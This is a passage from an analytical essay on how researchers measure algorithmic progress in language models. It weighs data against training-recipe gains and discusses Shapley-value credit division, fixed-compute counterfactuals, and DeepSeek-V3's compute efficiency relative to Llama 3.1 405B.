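score = baseline + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

This explains 88% of the variance, so a newer dataset adds roughly the same number of points to an old recipe as to a new one. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. The remaining 12% includes random noise and any interaction between recipe and data.

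The joint compute gain of 15× is only about a third of the product of the separate gains from better data and a better recipe, though independent gains might be expected to multiply. The curve that relates score to compute could explain the gap. If every doubling of compute raises the score equally, effects that add in score multiply in compute. Suppose that better data adds 6 points, a better recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. If 6 points take 12 times the compute, then 3 points take about 3.5 times and 9 points take about 42 times.

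Now suppose that the 2019 model's score rises faster as its compute grows, so that the last 3 points take only 1.25 times more compute. The total is then 15×, even though the points still add up exactly. Scores on multiple-choice tests could well behave like this in small models, because they start near guessing, 25% on a question with four options, and barely move until the model has learned something relevant. A steepening curve has this effect if the gain is measured as the extra compute the 2019 model would need to catch up. If the gain is measured as the compute the 2025 model could do without, a flattening curve would have the same effect.

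The recipe and the data may also interact. The joint gain depends mostly on two cells of the grid, the 2019 recipe with 2019 data and the 2025 recipe with 2025 data, and an additive model can fit the grid well while overestimating one corner. Gundlach and colleagues found that parts of the recipe gained less in combination than their separate gains predicted.

How much credit data and recipe each get depends on which is changed first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, switching to 2025 data first gives 12.0×, and the newer recipe then adds only about 1.25×. Switching the recipe first gives 3.7×, and the newer data then adds about 4×. Data contributes far more in the first order but only slightly more in the second. Patel and Han's headline ratio of 3.24 to 1 lies between the ratios for the two orders and shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the period.

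### What the recipes leave out

GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison covers only later refinements. It doesn't include the move from the LSTM, which accounts for by far the largest share of the reconstructed gain since 2012.

The model representing 2025, OLMo-2, is a dense Transformer, so the comparison also leaves out the saving from mixture of experts. Tian and colleagues' law puts that saving at about 3.5× at 10^19 FLOP, which is within the range of their experiments. Multiplying it by the recipe gain of 3.7× would give about 13×, slightly more than the gain from data. The combined gain is probably smaller, since such gains rarely multiply fully, but data's lead in this experiment partly reflects the choice of OLMo-2 for 2025.

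Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that model research mattered much less than data work. They think better recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, gradients (the signals that adjust the parameters) can explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Much of the research on normalization, initialization, sparse attention and efficient software removed such obstacles. They compare the result to a container ship, which may be no faster than a sailboat but carries far more cargo and can withstand rough water.

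This argument is reasonable, but the experiment can't test it because a run of 10^19 FLOP meets few of these obstacles. A method that prevents a much larger run from collapsing would show a gain near 1 at 10^19 FLOP, and at the scale where the old recipe fails, the gain would be undefined. The 3.7× therefore measures only one of the purposes of a recipe.

### Whether the gain from data shrinks with scale

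The gain from data may not carry over to larger models either. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit so much from clean text because they have little capacity to waste. A large model can still learn from a lot of poor text, as Mohri and colleagues found with unfiltered web pages.

Patel and Han add that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla allocation recommends, to make them cheaper to run. A filtered dataset then runs out at a much lower level of training compute. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, DCLM-Baseline has enough text for a training run of only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute it allows at 20 tokens per parameter. Beyond that, the developer has to repeat the data or use lower-quality text.

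But the gain from data relative to 2019 could still grow with compute because newer datasets contain more text, even as the part that comes from careful selection shrinks. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for a single pass up to about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a run at Patel and Han's largest budget probably didn't have to repeat any text. If so, the 12.0× comes almost entirely from the quality of the text. A run of 10^23 FLOP would have to repeat OpenWebText about 64 times, and its disadvantage against a dataset of trillions of tokens would be far larger.

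The best evidence from larger runs comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project in which researchers trained models with a fixed recipe on many datasets. Gundlach and colleagues cite it to support their upper limit of 3× for data. At 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, while the project's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, was about 10 times more efficient.

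The 3× fits Patel and Han's 12.0× better than it might seem, because it covers datasets from before 2024, while UltraFineWeb and DCLM-Baseline came later and use trained classifiers to choose text. If classifiers account for most of the gain, data improved slowly for several years and then quickly, and an average of 1.51× a year describes neither period well. DataComp-LM also shows that a large gain from data can persist at a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget, though the comparison is inexact because the two projects used different tests and reference datasets.

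### Benchmarks and loss give different answers

Measuring gains by benchmark scores may favour data. UltraFineWeb's creators chose its text to improve model performance, which usually means benchmark scores. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which filtering with a quality classifier could raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. In that case, the same dataset would show a large gain on OLMES and almost none on loss.

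So the 12.0× can't simply fill the 6.5-fold gap between Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction and Ho and colleagues' perplexity-based estimate of 22,000-fold. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that better data mainly improves benchmark scores and useful applications, and only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed text. That seems too strong as a general rule, because data that resembles the test text can improve perplexity a lot. Adding Wikipedia and other good sources to a copy of GPT-3's training text cut perplexity on WikiText by about a third.

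Researchers can compare the losses of models trained on different data by testing every model on the same unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses one such comparison, in which OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The comparison combines the effects of compute, data and recipes, so it can't show which of them caused the acceleration.

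Results on a shared test also depend on the training data. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the AI company's models with leading open ones on three kinds of held-out text, using loss in bits per byte to remove differences between tokenizers. The table shows how many times more compute each open model used than Magic's recipe would need for the same loss.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
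|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Reasoning on maths problems | 127× | 58× | 15× |

On code, Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost the same as its advantage over Nemotron 3 Ultra, but on maths it is more than eight times larger. A difference in architecture is unlikely to produce this pattern, and a more likely cause is that NVIDIA trained Nemotron on more mathematical text. Magic's comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and recipe, and the variation between columns suggests that a good part of any single figure reflects the mix of training text.

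### The wider case for data

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in a 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's review calls the essay the best argument for this position that the reviewer knows of. According to Millidge, developers have moved from training on barely curated web pages to training on heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well.

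Developers' spending on data supports this. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, and Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated environments in which models practise tasks. This spending shows that the companies expect data to help, but not how much compute the data saves. Much of the money also pays for data used after the main training run, a stage that Patel and Han didn't study.

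Epoch AI also points out that models improved a great deal in the year before its review, although training compute grew little. Gains that depend on scale can't explain that, because they grow only when compute does. This is a good argument against treating scale-dependence as the only explanation for progress, but it doesn't distinguish better data from new recipes, since both can help without more compute.

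Comparing released models doesn't settle the question either. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about 10 times less compute than two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The commenter took this as a sign of large gains that didn't come from distillation or from text aimed at the benchmark. Gopher also divided its compute less efficiently between model size and training text.

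Byrnes replied that the training text could explain the gap. Gopher's dataset contained about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the Pile, the public dataset that the other two used. Byrnes acknowledged that DeepMind might also have had better settings or unpublished methods. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether the text explains the gap, because nobody has trained Pythia's recipe on Gopher's text. Patel and Han's experiment is valuable mainly because it makes this kind of swap.

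Byrnes roughly guessed that data contributed 8× and learning algorithms 5× to the saving in nanochat, the program that matches GPT-2 for about 600 times less money. The product, 40×, is also close to Patel and Han's 44×. But Patel and Han measured a gain of only 15× from data and recipes together. Combined with Byrnes's figures for hardware and software, that would bring the total saving to about 225×. Something else would have to account for the rest, or the gains would have to combine better in nanochat than they did in the grid.

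### Synthetic data and distillation

Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, text that AI models write to train other models. They think it may be important, because the internet isn't growing fast enough to supply ever-larger training runs and developers can only improve a fixed collection of text so much.

Some developers have models rewrite existing web pages instead of inventing new text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes a project called BeyondWeb, in which training on rewritten text was 7.7 times faster than training on raw web data. That figure doesn't count the compute used for rewriting. Rewriting packs more information into each token, and converting pages into questions and answers makes the text more like the conversations the finished model will have.

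Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. Measured in the usual way, this is a gain of more than 30×, which is larger than the total improvement in Patel and Han's grid.

The usual calculation counts only the student's compute. If BERT took 100 units to train, DistilBERT took 3, so a developer who had to train the teacher first used 103 units and saved nothing. Distillation saves compute when one teacher trains many students. With 20 students like DistilBERT, the total is 160 units, or 8 per student, a gain of 12.5×.

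Distillation also falls short of a true compute-equivalent gain. If a developer's largest model used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce most of its abilities with less compute, but it doesn't let the developer train a better model with the same 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying compute by the distillation gain to get "effective compute" therefore overstates what the developer can build.

These techniques could account for some of the very fast rates of progress that researchers have estimated from released models. Epoch AI isn't sure that they do, because some of those studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found rapid progress.

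They also blur the distinction between data and algorithms. Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce it. The commenter cited AlphaGo Zero, whose training data came entirely from games of Go it played against itself. The classifier that selected UltraFineWeb's text raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Patel and Han count it as data because it acts before training starts, but it is itself a trained model, and improving it would count as better data even if no one collected new pages.

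## Dividing the credit between algorithms and compute

In Patel and Han's experiment, the split of credit between data and recipes depended on which changed first. The same is true when researchers divide the improvement in language models between algorithms and compute. If a method's gain grows with scale, part of the improvement requires both the new method and the extra compute, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

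### Why the order changes the answer

Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP to a modern Transformer trained with 10^22. The power laws that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give these excess losses:

| Design | 10^16 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation, because their largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

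The logarithm of excess loss is the most useful scale for this comparison. A method with a scale-invariant gain lowers it by the same amount at every budget, so the order of the changes matters only if the two designs have different slopes. Here the natural logarithm falls by 1.47 in total, and the developer can get there by two routes:

| Order | Credit to the algorithm | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
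| Algorithm first, then compute | 0.18 (12%) | 1.28 (88%) |
| Compute first, then algorithm | 0.54 (37%) | 0.93 (63%) |

The calculations in both rows are correct, but the developer makes the two changes in a different order. In the first row, the developer replaces the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP, where the Transformer helps only a little, and then scales up the Transformer. In the second row, the developer scales up the LSTM and then replaces it at 10^22 FLOP, where the Transformer helps much more.

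They differ by 0.36, or about a quarter of the whole improvement. This is the interaction, and it equals the difference between the two exponents multiplied by the logarithm of the increase in compute:

(0.093 − 0.067) × ln(10^6) ≈ 0.36

With equal exponents it would be zero. Otherwise it keeps growing as compute grows.

Researchers who express progress as effective compute choose, often without noticing, whether to credit the algorithm or compute first. An LSTM would need about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the Transformer at 10^22 FLOP, so effective compute in LSTM terms rises by 9.5 orders of magnitude. Six of those come from the increase in actual compute and the other 3.5, or 37%, come from the algorithm, the same share it gets when it is credited last. In Transformer terms, the algorithm's share is 12%.

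### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. It was designed for dividing a payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else has joined. For n factors, the credit of factor i is

credit(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders in which the factors could change. S is the set of factors that changed before i in a given order, and v(S) is the improvement when only the factors in S have their new values. Two factors have only two orders, so the algorithm in the example gets about 25% of the credit (the average of 12% and 37%), and compute gets the other 75%.

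*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the main reasons for using this average. The credits always add up to the total improvement, and two factors that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these two conditions and a few similar ones.

The rule splits the interaction in half by convention, which is not a finding about causes. Without the Transformer, a developer who had reached 10^22 FLOP would have lost 37% of the improvement, not 25%. The Shapley value is suited to dividing credit when there is no reason to prefer one order of adding the factors, but it does not measure the effect of removing a factor.

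The choice of scale matters too. Here are the algorithm's shares in the same example on three scales:

| What the shares divide | Algorithm first | Algorithm last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of excess loss | 12% | 37% | 25% |
| Excess loss | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 46% | 6% | 26% |

Measuring the gains in perplexity reverses the result. Perplexity falls from about 193 to 15, and a given cut in loss lowers it by more points while it is still high. Each change therefore gets more credit when it comes first than when it comes last. With plain excess loss, the order seems not to matter only because of a coincidence in the chosen budgets. With an end point of 10^24 FLOP, the algorithm's share would be 20% if it came first and 17% if it came last.

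The Shapley value is fairly steady here, at 22% to 26%, but a share of a logarithm looks precise even when the multiplier behind it is very uncertain. Making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, with the lines pivoting at 10^16 FLOP, moves the Shapley share on the logarithmic scale only between about 22% and 28%. The same change moves the reconstructed historical gain between 485-fold and 35,860-fold.

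### Shapley shares for real models

Ho and colleagues applied the Shapley value to the statistical formula behind the 22,000-fold estimate. The formula has four factors: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and how efficiently models use each of them. For a pair of models, they calculated how much each factor lowers the predicted perplexity, averaged over the possible orders of changing the factors. The contributions of parameters and tokens add up to the share of scaling, and the contributions of the two efficiency factors add up to the share of algorithms.

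| From | To | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Overall, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains to the scaling of compute and data and 5–40% to algorithms. The share of algorithms is smaller for later pairs. They think the most likely reason is that developers began to spend much more on compute around 2018. They found it less convincing that the Transformer was the last pivotal invention or that innovation slowed down, because their estimated rate of algorithmic progress didn't fall after 2018 and may have risen slightly.

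The averaging deals with order, but the formula still ties algorithmic quality only to the date. The 21% credited to algorithms for the step from the LSTM to the Transformer is therefore two years of average progress, and it would be the same if the 2018 model had been another LSTM of the same size. The formula also has to assign any interaction between algorithms and compute to one of its four factors. Epoch AI warns in its summary of the work that better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, which makes them hard to separate. If developers with better methods used less text, which is the selection bias Whitfill describes, the true share of algorithms is lower than the table shows.

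The same team also used a second method, which gives algorithms more of the credit. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023 while algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%. The two methods can give different results because this one measures compute saved, while the Shapley shares measure reductions in perplexity.

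Erdil and Besiroglu had used Shapley values for image classification two years earlier. Their formula predicts accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from the date, the compute and the number of training images. Algorithms' share of the credit ranged from 71% for the step from AlexNet (2012) to ResNeXt-101 down to 25% for the step from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and larger model. Compute mostly got 30–55%, and data got 10–30% where the number of training images grew. As in language, algorithms mattered more in the early years.

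Repeating the calculation with the log odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy changed the shares credited to algorithms by less than two percentage points. This is a useful check on how accuracy is measured, but the formula still assumes that algorithms improve at the same yearly rate for small and large models.

### Holding compute fixed

A counterfactual attribution estimates how much algorithms would have achieved if compute had not grown. In the LSTM example, this means changing the algorithm and leaving compute at its starting level. This is the right method for finding out what the growth of compute made possible, and it requires no averaging.

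Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic progress at about 20× for a training run fixed at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360× at 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is a little over a third of the larger one.

Forethought made a similar comparison with the figures from the paper's first version. With compute rising over the period, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025, a doubling time of about 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155×, a doubling time of about 13 months. The Transformer accounts for nearly all of the 155×. The smaller refinements and mixture of experts together give only 2.6×, which would be a doubling time of nearly six years.

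The result also depends on the budget at which compute is held fixed. Raising that budget from 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP increases total progress several-fold, and neither budget is a more natural choice than the other. For example, 10^16 FLOP is less than developers of serious language models used even in 2017, and a comparison there reflects very little of what the Transformer was useful for. The total also depends on which model has the budget. By the current fits, total progress at 10^18 FLOP is about 60× if the LSTM has that budget and about 160× if the Transformer does.

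A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes researchers would have invented the same methods with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that they developed methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for ways to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The 20× and 155× figures measure the value of existing inventions in small runs, so they may understate what researchers would have achieved if they had been limited to such runs. However, less compute would also have meant fewer experiments.

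Erdil and Besiroglu describe a fixed-compute test by Andrej Karpathy, who took a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques such as dropout and AdamW. These cut the error rate by more than half without any extra compute or data. But when Karpathy shrank a Vision Transformer, a Transformer for images, to the same amount of compute, it performed badly. At 1989 levels of compute, some inventions from the following 33 years would therefore get a good deal of credit, and others none.

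A complete test would run new algorithms on old hardware and old algorithms on new hardware. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that did this for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Modern solvers on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, so better programs and better hardware seem to have mattered about equally. For language models, the most important of these combinations is a very large LSTM, and nobody has trained one.

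Researchers can also compare released models trained with similar amounts of compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues examined how much less compute later models needed to reach a given capability, and how much more capable they were at a given amount of compute. The second comparison holds compute fixed and doesn't require extrapolating LSTM results. But the developers of a small model released in 2024 could use what the field had learned from large runs, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without those runs.

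### Credit by subtraction

A third approach estimates how much of the progress came from compute and attributes the rest to algorithms or other advances. It doesn't require identifying the inventions, but any error in the compute estimate carries over to the remainder.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this approach on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, correcting the scores for guessing, and fitted the equation

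log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 · log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time and represents shared algorithmic progress. The developer term represents "secret sauce", the data, methods and engineering skill that give one company a consistent advantage. The remainder is specific to each model. From the first period to the last, the period term rose by 0.69. Dividing this by 0.79, the rise in log-odds per order of magnitude of compute, gives 0.88 orders of magnitude, so shared progress had the same effect as about 7.5 times more compute.

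Mertens and colleagues then divided the credit for two kinds of improvement. The first is the rise in the best score, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The second is the fall in the compute needed to score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| | Best score | Cheapest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Score | 30% to 85% | 17% to 18% |
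| Change from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Change from shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Change from the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Change from the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first column, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. In the second, compute fell 50-fold, and shared progress and secret sauce made up for the drop in about equal parts. The same equation therefore supports "scale drives progress" if the question is how the best models got better, and "algorithms drive progress" if the question is how a given ability came to need less compute.

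They also used Shapley values, but to divide the differences between models rather than the improvement over time. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained unexplained. Shared progress explained only 3–10%, depending on the sample. A method that every developer adopts in the same month raises all scores but explains almost none of the differences between them, so this share doesn't measure how important shared progress was.

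The order doesn't matter in this equation only because it adds its terms together and leaves out any interaction between them. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of compute over time, but the effect does seem to change with scale. Among the major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds for models below the median compute and only 0.47 for those above it. With the lower figure, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise at the frontier, roughly two-thirds, instead of all of it. The −1.3 for GPT-4.5 is consistent with this, since a line too steep for the largest models would overpredict their scores.

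The compute figures for the big proprietary models are also outside estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is about 40 times the 10^26 that Forethought gives for current runs. If GPT-4.5 had used 10^26 FLOP, compute would get only about two-thirds of the credit, even with the original slope. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates, and scaling remained the largest source of improvement at the frontier. That conclusion seems sound, but scaling does not seem to explain all of the improvement.

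Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, applied subtraction to people's work instead of test scores. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of 13 language models that Merali assigned at random. The division of credit takes four steps:

1. Relate the time taken to the model's release date. Each year of progress cut the time by about 8.3%.
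2. Relate the time taken to training compute instead. Each tenfold increase cut it by about 6%.
3. Multiply by the growth in compute, about sixfold a year. Compute then accounts for 4.8% a year.
4. Subtract. The remaining 3.5% is the share of algorithms.

Merali calls the last figure a Solow residual, the economists' term for such a remainder. The paper gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithms. However, 4.8 divided by 8.3 is 58%, and the paper's closing discussion uses 58% and 42%.

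Both pairs of numbers are very uncertain. The effect of compute has a p-value of about 0.31, and its margin of error is so wide that compute's true share could be anywhere from zero to the whole gain. The second step also gives compute some of the credit that belongs to algorithms, because it is a regression on compute alone and newer models had both more compute and better algorithms. Errors in the compute figures would instead make compute look less useful than it is. The remainder also includes better data and, in Merali's own description, users' learning.

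The result applies to time saved when people work with a chatbot, and it might not hold for other measures. On the analytical tasks, the models' own answers improved by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, but the work people produced with their help didn't improve. Merali's estimate that each year of progress saves workers about 8% of their time has a p-value of about 0.04, so it is much better supported than the split of that 8% between compute and algorithms.

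## DeepSeek-V3 and catching up with less compute

If a method's gain grows with compute, a developer with more compute benefits more from it than a developer with less, even when both know the method. DeepSeek-V3 seems to be a counterexample. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this language model in December 2024, while US export controls limited the company's access to the best chips. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but was trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

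### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Microsoft's page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
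| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Parameters | 671B, with 37B active per token | 405B, all active |
| Training tokens | 14.8T | about 15.6T |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Llama's compute figure comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 6ND rule gives DeepSeek-V3's compute figure and Llama's token count. Sanderson and colleagues divide Llama's GPU-hours by DeepSeek-V3's to get a compute-equivalent gain of about 11×, but they warn that several other differences confound the comparison.

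The difference in chips matters little here. Dividing compute by GPU-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per hour for both models, so the ratio between them is about the same in FLOP as in GPU-hours. They also trained on about the same amount of text, so the saving comes from doing less computation per token. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama.

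Differences in training text are a bigger problem for the comparison. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and programming in its text, and reports that its base model was especially strong in code and maths. Meta credits most of Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 to better data and larger scale. The comparison relies on benchmarks, and models tend to score higher on these when their training text resembles the tests. DeepSeek also trained the finished chat model on reasoning from its R1 series, so that version's scores partly reflect distillation.

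DeepSeek-V3 also trained on more text for its active size than Llama did, with 400 tokens per active parameter compared with about 39. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a dense model with DeepSeek's active size and text would have used 2.3 times more compute than it needed for its loss, so the 11× may understate how good DeepSeek's methods were. But the formula may not apply to a mixture of experts. If all 671 billion parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V3 trained on 22 tokens per parameter, close to the usual 20.

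DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.576 million, at $2 per GPU-hour, excludes earlier research and ablation experiments. For example, DeepSeek tested its 8-bit training method on models of two smaller sizes, for about a trillion tokens, before using it in the full run. Developing such a model therefore takes more than $6 million. The exclusion hardly affects the ratio of 11, because Meta's GPU-hours also cover only training.

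DeepSeek's advantage is less certain across a larger set of models. In Mertens and colleagues' regression on 809 models, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while the coefficient for Meta implies a factor of 4.8. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, however, DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta. This agrees with the direct comparison but is based on only 61 models. The estimate for DeepSeek would also be too low if the parameter counts included inactive experts.

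### The methods that needed a large run

DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts architecture could account for the whole difference. Tian and colleagues' law gives a compute saving of about 12× for a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute and share of active experts, compared with about 4× at 10^20 FLOP. The 12× figure extrapolates the law four orders of magnitude beyond their experiments.

Meta had ten times more compute and so stood to gain even more, but it chose a dense model to make training as stable as possible, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests why this might be common. A failed experiment wastes far more compute when the run is many times larger, so the biggest developers may prefer proven recipes, while a shortage of compute pushes smaller ones to take risks. Scale-dependence determines only how much a developer could gain from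 a method, and a cautious developer may not adopt it.

DeepSeek's work on communication helps only in large clusters. The company spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight machines, and sending data between them took about as long as the computing. DeepSeek rearranged the work so that both happen at once, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. A model that fits on one machine doesn't have this delay between machines. These changes save hours, so gains measured in FLOP don't include them.

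Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory when the model generates text. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers could in theory double the speed of the main operations at any scale, but it gets harder in larger models because the chip keeps too few digits while adding, and the resulting errors grow as models get wider. In DeepSeek's tests, sums of 4,096 products were off by up to nearly 2%. Josephson writes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, which is true of the mixture of experts and the communication work but not obviously of the rest.

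### What two developers gain from the same idea

Gundlach and colleagues argue that larger developers have gained more from algorithmic progress. They estimate that developers at the compute frontier have gained a factor in the tens of thousands, though their current total for 2023 is 3,360×. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a gain of 20×, which is less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law.

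The LSTM and the Transformer show how this works for a single idea. Suppose one developer can spend 10^16 FLOP and another 10^18. Both train LSTMs, and then both read about the Transformer. If each wants only to match its old model, the published gains at roughly those two losses are 7.9× and 29×, so the larger developer saves a much bigger factor. If each spends its whole budget on a Transformer instead, the fitted power laws give these results:

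| | 10^16 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss of the LSTM | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Excess loss of the Transformer | 2.80 | 1.83 |
| LSTM compute needed to match the Transformer | 1.5 × 10^17 (15×) | 9 × 10^19 (90×) |

The last column extends both lines beyond the experiments. Measured in LSTM compute, the larger developer's lead grows from 100-fold to about 600-fold, but the difference in loss grows only from 0.89 to 0.98.

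The smaller developer still needs 100 times more compute to catch up, as before, because both developers are now on the Transformer's curve. But it needs only about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, four times its budget, to reach the loss that its rival had with an LSTM. So the new method greatly reduces the compute needed to reach the old frontier, but it also advances the frontier.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) name these two results in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The "access effect" is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given performance, and the "performance effect" is the rise in the performance that a given investment buys. In the example, the access effect cuts the investment needed to reach an excess loss of 2.47 by a factor of about 25. The performance effect lowers excess loss by 0.56 for the smaller developer and 0.64 for the larger one.

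Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread while the largest investors keep finding new ones first. Their argument holds even if the savings are the same at every scale, because a parallel shift of the curve helps everybody and leaves the leader ahead. A steeper curve adds to the leader's advantage. They also note that this advantage shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so better ones hardly matter.

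### Whether small experiments can find the idea

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited compute could make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. Their fits suggest that the risk of missing the Transformer was small. The fitted lines for the two designs cross at around 10^13 FLOP when extended to smaller scales, so a researcher who compared the designs at 10^16 FLOP would have seen a clear advantage for the Transformer.

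*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at full speed could do that in about an hour and a half. A cap of eight H100s, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations.

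Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, but the compute count behind this inference omits failed experiments and later checks that a method still helps in large models. Scale-dependence matters most in those checks. The compute used for innovations also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, but some of those, such as ways to split a model over many chips, still needed a large cluster to test.

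Josephson expects export controls to slow progress because they make it harder to find and validate the methods with the largest gains. He reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress didn't slow when fewer developers could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that even small experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal most scale-dependent methods.

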